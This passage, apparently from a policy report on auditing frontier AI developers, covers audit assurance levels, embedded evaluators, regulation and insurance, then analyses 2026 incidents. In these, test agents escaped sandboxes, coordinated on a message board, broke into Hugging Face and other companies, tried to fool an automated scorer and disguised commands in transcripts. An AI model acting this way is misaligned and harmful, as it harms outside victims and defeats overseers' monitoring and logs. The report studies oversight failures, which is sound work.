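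| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, the hardware itself and short-notice inspections, by several separate teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

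An audit's conclusions become more useful at higher levels. At AAL-1 an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2 the auditor might add that it had reproduced the company's own tests and that the company had followed its release procedure. At AAL-3 the auditor could say that the developer hadn't secretly carried out any large training runs.

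To say that, the auditor has to account for the developer's computing power. Suppose the developer's chips could do 100 units of work in a month, of which 90 appear in its logs and another 7 were lost to repairs and idle time. A secret training run would have to fit into the remaining 3 units, unless somebody had falsified the logs. AAL-4 is meant for cases where falsified logs are a real possibility. The proposal suggests using it to check an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's records.

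AVERI and its co-authors recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Finding qualified people and agreeing on access are much harder than paying for an audit. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 averaged about $5 million an hour, so even a $600,000 audit would cost it about seven minutes of revenue.

The assurance levels measure how confident the auditor is in its conclusions, so an auditor could reach AAL-3 and still find that the safeguards are poor. The field also lacks detailed, agreed criteria for passing, so auditors often have to use the developer's own policies. A frontier audit can therefore share the main weakness of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which is that it confirms a company met a standard it set for itself.

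### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-level access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams.

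METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. The architecture details could matter a great deal, because a new architecture might make a model harder to monitor. METR may tell readers that Anthropic has removed something and whether it agrees with the removal, which helps but wouldn't let outsiders judge the risk for themselves.

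Other evaluators get less information. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. A middle tier of evaluators gets more information than SecureBio and can publish freely.

The consultancy Accenture is a more awkward choice because Anthropic pays for its work and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic had named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, although METR was the only evaluator in the top tier by mid-October. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be large enough to meet that standard, but a business partner still has a reason to want favorable findings. A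 group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer.

METR has the opposite problem, as it is independent but tiny. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of experience. He still thought the arrangement was better than none. It would be difficult to scale up, because six people at each of five developers would make 30, which could be METR's entire staff.

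OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but finds that the terms don't give them employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He reads this as a retreat and hopes the pilot leads to something better.

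### The White House accord

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. According to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent external auditors "or evaluators". This wording makes the pledge much easier to keep, because a short test of a single model might count. OpenAI can therefore plausibly claim to have met the accord while falling short of what Altman promised 17 days before the signing.

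The accord is voluntary. Tom's Guide notes that companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

David Sacks's suggestion about executives' liability cover could supply some of the missing force. An outside auditor would strengthen the threat of losing that cover, because executives can't hide a finding that the auditor also has on file. But the threat works only if the auditor finds the problem, somebody sues the executives and the policy's wording lets the insurer refuse to pay. The threat would also give executives a reason to prefer an auditor who writes little down.

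### What the law requires

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 framework, proposes that developers regularly have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of their tests and risk reports. Anthropic says this goes further than California and New York law, which require developers to publish a safety framework and assessments of their models. The interview *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses the weaknesses of both states' laws and the case for auditing organisations instead of individual models.

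The European Union comes closer to imposing a legal duty. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model goes on sale. Signing is optional, but it helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act. Many developers had signed by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not. A signatory that can't find a qualified evaluator is excused, so the shortage of auditors weakens the requirement.

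Where no law requires an audit, it depends on a request from someone the developer wants to please. Customers can't press a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't prioritize selling to them. Trout and colleagues want insurers to consider which standards an applicant has been audited against, but that has little effect while insurers offer frontier developers so little catastrophe cover.

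### Private auditors with government recognition

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". A government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to work out how to achieve it. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that did the job badly.

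Dean Ball, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, has proposed a voluntary version in which a developer that accepted the standards of a recognised private body would gain protection from some lawsuits. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, had a similar plan in which the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify developers. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have required auditors to enrol with the state.

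Supporters of private auditing argue that governments struggle to hire enough experts and to keep up with the technology. *Frontier AI Auditing*, co-written by Ball, also warns against giving one institution too much power over AI. It proposes private auditors who work under public rules, as in financial auditing. The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic makes the worry about power easier to understand, since a government that punishes a developer for its safety conditions might also pressure an auditor.

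As with SOC 2 reports, the main danger is that strict auditors lose business to lenient ones. Legal protection makes this worse, because a lenient certificate could also stop victims from suing. An auditor can also become lenient without competition. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

The usual protection is to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, typically to 10 or 15 per cent. This is hard when there are so few frontier developers. An auditor with equal fees from each client would need at least seven clients to stay under 15 per cent, and at least eleven to stay under 10 per cent. It could also take on smaller AI companies, but then it would spend less time on the models that matter most.

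It would be better if developers didn't choose their own auditors. A regulator could collect fees from all the developers, assign the auditors and have another team repeat some of the audits. The proposal doesn't settle on a payment model, but it calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026 and would bar developers from paying for audits at AAL-3. It also calls for a supervisory body like the one that oversees American financial auditors, with most of its board from outside the AI and auditing industries. Ball's version needs these protections more than Hadfield and Clark's because its certificate would limit lawsuits, which makes it worth more to a developer.

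### The November call for mandatory checks

In June 2026, Amodei called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block dangerous models, much as regulators certify aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. His essay of 30 November, published with the news of the training delay, goes further, calling for mandatory tests by government agencies or outside organisations they license, and for embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Under this proposal, Mathur reports, regulators could block a developer from training a model, using it internally or selling it. That would cover the internal risks Apollo describes, which a check before release comes too late to prevent.

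Anthropic has something to gain from such a law because its rivals would have to accept the scrutiny it has already accepted voluntarily. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and the same law would let a regulator stop Anthropic. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, though it is hard to tell why from a single day's price.

By the end of November, Amodei's plan was still only a proposal, and it depends on auditors who mostly don't exist yet. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made the same criticism of a plan by OpenAI, which gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on who would assess the models or how. The institute expected much of that work to fall to policymakers. If Congress adopted Amodei's plan before anyone had trained the auditors, the regulator would have to license weak auditors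 or hold up models that nobody was available to check.

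## Testing the four routes against the incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from four frontier developers broke into the computer systems of real organisations during tests. The incidents resemble two kinds of event in California's definition of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control, but none of the reported damage came close to the definition's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. They are still a good test of whether certificates, audits, insurance or contracts could have prevented such an event, detected it or penalised anyone for it.

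### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it can hack. They switch off some safeguards to see what it could do for a determined criminal, and run the test in a sandbox, a set of computers meant to be isolated from the outside world. In June and July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on several models. A research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release caused most of the trouble. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Many agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat.

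The agents got out of the sandbox and found a place to leave messages for one another. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

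OpenAI had several warnings before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led on-call staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July staff discovered that an internal service had been compromised at administrator level. They repaired it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response didn't yet understand what the message board meant.

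Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably the attackers.

### Breaches at an outside tester

OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed. Four runs reached one company's production database. In another run, a model published malicious software, which 15 real systems ran before the public registry removed it about an hour later. In the remaining run, an unreleased model broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified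 the target as real.

All six runs took place in or through a test environment operated by Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. In one scenario, Irregular had also invented a company whose name turned out to match a real website.

Irregular told OpenAI, another of its customers, on 29 July that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website in the same way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reports that Meta also learned of its case from Irregular. A person familiar with the matter told Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that the model involved, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the victim's internal systems. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May.

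The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in its own tests, in which it had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools. It found 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits, two of them involving an OpenAI model, according to OpenAI (2026).

| Tests | First incident | Discovery | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | 11 July, at Hugging Face | By 16 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July |
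| Anthropic's, with Irregular | April | 24 July | Anthropic |
| Google's, with Irregular | May | Late July | Irregular |
| AI Security Institute's | 25 July or later | 28 July | The institute |

The institute's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. At Irregular, some breaches went unnoticed for about three months, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either. Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's investigation led to OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic then alerted Irregular. If Hugging Face had missed the attack or kept quiet about it, the breaches at Irregular might have stayed hidden much longer.

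### Whether a certificate could have helped

Anthropic had held its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for over a year when the first of these breaches happened, but it didn't say in its announcement of the certificate whether the scope includes hacking tests before release. If it does, an auditor had reason under the standard's supplier controls to ask how Anthropic knew that Irregular's machines were offline. Anthropic has since promised "more rigorous assurance work with the vendors we rely on", which suggests that its earlier checks weren't thorough enough.

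An auditor who sampled test records would almost certainly have missed the problem. A random sample of 25 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 0.1 per cent chance of including one of the six, and a 95 per cent chance would have required a sample of about 55,000. Trying to reach an outside website from the test machine before each run would have been far quicker. A bank should make the same kind of check before an attack test on its refund agent, because a "copy that moves no real money" may still have a working connection to the payment system.

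A management-system certificate looks more relevant to the Hugging Face attack than a product certificate. OpenAI's tools raised alerts, but the people who saw them either didn't stop the test or didn't tell those who could. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. ISO/IEC 42001 covers such matters, including who is responsible for a risk and how staff report concerns. If a certificate had covered the research systems, an auditor could have asked who had authority to stop a hacking test and found the weakness a year in advance. An annual audit was unlikely to catch the incident in progress, because only 46 days passed between the agents' first unauthorised internet access and the break-in, and the audit had about one chance in eight of falling in that period.

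A product certificate could have been accurate but irrelevant to the July incident. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect customers' data or how its products worked. It later tested the model's tendency to attack infrastructure and found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls could reduce it more than 100-fold. A certifier testing the product would have seen those controls, which the agents in July didn't have.

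### What outside investigators found afterwards

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts. OpenAI didn't pay them, but gave METR about $400,000 worth of free model use. OpenAI also set the dates they could investigate, could remove any non-public information from their report, and left its own response and planned fixes out of scope. The investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced their drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

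Even under those terms, Wijk and colleagues reached a somewhat different conclusion from OpenAI. OpenAI describes agents looking for answers online as a primary driver of the attack, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers wouldn't stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

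In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had made a command look different from the one that ran, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators read. Auditors and insurers have good reason to ask for logs, but for an agent this capable they also need records that the agent can't alter, such as a separate record of network traffic.

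An embedded evaluator with employee-like access might have seen the June alert and had less reason than OpenAI's staff to keep the tests running. But METR's team started at Anthropic only in October. METR has called for independent investigations of why agents misbehave. These would look for the training that caused the behaviour and check whether the developer's planned fix addresses it. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and that METR suggests a narrower one first to give the public the basic facts.

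### Who checks the tester

Irregular, a specialist firm with about 35 employees, was valued at $450 million last year, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, which relays a CNBC report. Four competing developers relied on it, and one faulty setup let models from all four attack outsiders. An insurer covering all four could have faced claims under four policies for one mistake. The shortage of skilled testers creates accumulation risk in the same way as a shared model does.

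Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the incidents to human error in choosing the fictional name and to problems with the controls on internet access. It says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. It also argues that they are hard for a monitor to spot, since a hacking test is full of activity that looks like an attack. This argument is fair for transcripts but much weaker for network traffic, because any outside connection is suspicious if the test is supposed to be offline.

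Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic reports that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario and attributes them to a misunderstanding between the two companies. On 3 November Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation controls hadn't been configured for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). A critic told The Record that nothing in Irregular's post was "falsifiable by an outside reader", because it gave no dates or named owners for the fixes.

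An outside examination of Irregular could have supplied those details, but nobody seems to have required one, and in 2025 the UK government thought it too early to accredit such firms. The institute's experience shows that public funding doesn't remove the danger, though its monitoring worked much faster. Matt Fredrikson, whose company Gray Swan also tests leading models, told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026) that testers can follow every best practice and still probably "need new best practices". Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called cutting off the internet a matter of "basic control measures". Mittelsteadt's argument is the stronger one for Irregular, where internet access had been left open. Fredrikson's applies better to OpenAI, whose agents found previously unknown flaws.

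### What the contracts left out

In these tests the developer was the buyer, so it could have set the conditions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular don't quote their contracts, but the steps they announced suggest what was missing. In August OpenAI said it would review how it agrees scope with testers, approves internet access, sets rules for monitoring and stopping a test, and arranges for testers to report incidents. Irregular plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with its customers.

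A deadline for reporting incidents wouldn't have helped much. A clause requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery has no effect until someone discovers the breach, and the Gemini breaches went unreported from May until late July. A more useful clause would require the tester to prove before each run that the machines are offline, and to stop the run automatically if one connects to an outside address. Developers would also have to allow time for these checks, since Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to finish thousands of simulations.

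The bank's contract with its refund agent's vendor wouldn't have covered these failures, because it gives the bank rights over a product and none of the failures involved a product. The victims at Irregular were in a worse position, because nothing suggests they had any contract with the developer whose model attacked them. They had to rely on their own security and, after a loss, on the courts.

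### Whether insurance would have paid

If Hugging Face had a suitable cyber policy, it could have claimed the cost of its response, and the insurer could then have tried to recover the money from OpenAI. OpenAI's own cover is harder to judge. Some AI policies insure only a declared model used for its declared purpose, and an internal research model is unlikely to qualify. An insurer would also examine the decision of 27 June. Insurance covers losses that happen by chance, so the insurer might argue that OpenAI had known about the danger and let the test continue. OpenAI could reply that staff had seen agents misbehaving inside its own systems and had no reason to expect an attack on another company.

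Hunton observes that few corporate risk assessments consider AI systems acting on their own. An underwriter who asked only about products would have missed all of these tests. A question such as "Has any of your models reached the internet during a test that should have been offline?" might have led a developer to search its records before July.

Insurers reacted to the incidents, but the evidence is mostly about how little cover exists. George Lewin-Smith of Testudo said that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth", according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. He sells AI insurance, so scarcity helps his business. The same report says that insurers sell specialist policies to leading developers partly to reassure regulators and investors, since even a small policy shows that an outsider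 has assessed the risk. A policy offers little reassurance if that assessment left out internal research.

The incidents can't have caused most of the new AI exclusions. Verisk's forms were available from January, and the count of 4,078 filing records ended on 31 July, ten days after OpenAI admitted its role. Marsh's letter opposing exclusions came later, in October, but it concerned blanket clauses in ordinary businesses' policies, not developers' tests.

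### Who made the developers change

The first changes came from the developers. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July and, by 25 July, had stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack. It also delayed other large training runs. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began its review. Semafor reports that Irregular cut off internet access for the models it tests and, according to a person familiar with the matter, doesn't plan to restore it until it has a new containment process.

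None of the companies attributes these decisions to a certifier, an insurer or a customer. Publicity had more effect. Google had decided not to disclose its case because the model had done no damage, and compared it to a bug bounty, in which researchers find and report security flaws. Google told the three victims and federal authorities, but confirmed the breaches publicly only after questions from The Wall Street Journal, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. It did so in September, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed their own cases.

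Republicans and Democrats in Congress also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down, limit or suspend their models, StartupCafe reports. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, cited the recent breaches when he called for it to pass this year. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* attributes Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown to the breaches. The developers' promises to admit embedded evaluators came the same month, so outside assurance followed embarrassment, as it had with Zoom's security review.

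Customers had little visible influence. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned organisations that use AI agents that the risk was "no longer hypothetical", but this was not a demand from customers. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of Irregular's best-known customers, both said they would continue to work with it, so they did not use the contract penalty available to them, cancellation. Continuing may be sensible, because few firms can do the work and Irregular now has a strong reason to be careful.

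Anthropic and Irregular don't mention any suspended certificate or refused insurance renewal, but either could have happened, since a developer doesn't have to disclose them in an incident report. A buyer can ask the certifier whether the certificate is still valid and whether its scope has changed since July.

### Schemes built for products

The best defence of the commercial routes is that nobody designed them to control internal research. Customers pay for products that work, and the released products did. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the safeguards on their released models would have detected or blocked this behaviour. Testing models with the safeguards switched off is also a form of risk practice. A developer that never did so would have had no breach of this kind to report, but would have known less about what its model could do for a criminal.

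This defence holds for a SOC 2 report on ChatGPT or an AIUC-1 certificate for a voice agent. It is weaker for ISO/IEC 42001, which applies to organisations and lets them choose whether to include research in the scope. It also doesn't help the victims, who weren't customers of the tested models and never agreed to take part. And if developers use their newest models internally long before selling them, a scheme that starts at the point of sale will always miss that earlier use.

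The incidents are poor evidence about how often the routes succeed. If a certificate audit had led a developer to disconnect its test machines in 2025 and so prevented an incident in 2026, no newspaper would have reported it. The known cases also come from companies that searched for them. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and published six failures, while a developer that searched none would have found none. Ranking developers by the number of breaches they disclose would therefore penalise the most open ones.

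A developer's own records do contain some evidence of prevention. On 9 July, for example, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, though the agent later found a way round them. An auditor could ask every developer how many attempts its controls blocked, how many of those its staff investigated and how long the investigations took. Comparing those figures between test environments that outsiders had examined and those they hadn't would give better evidence of whether audits work than another list of break-ins.
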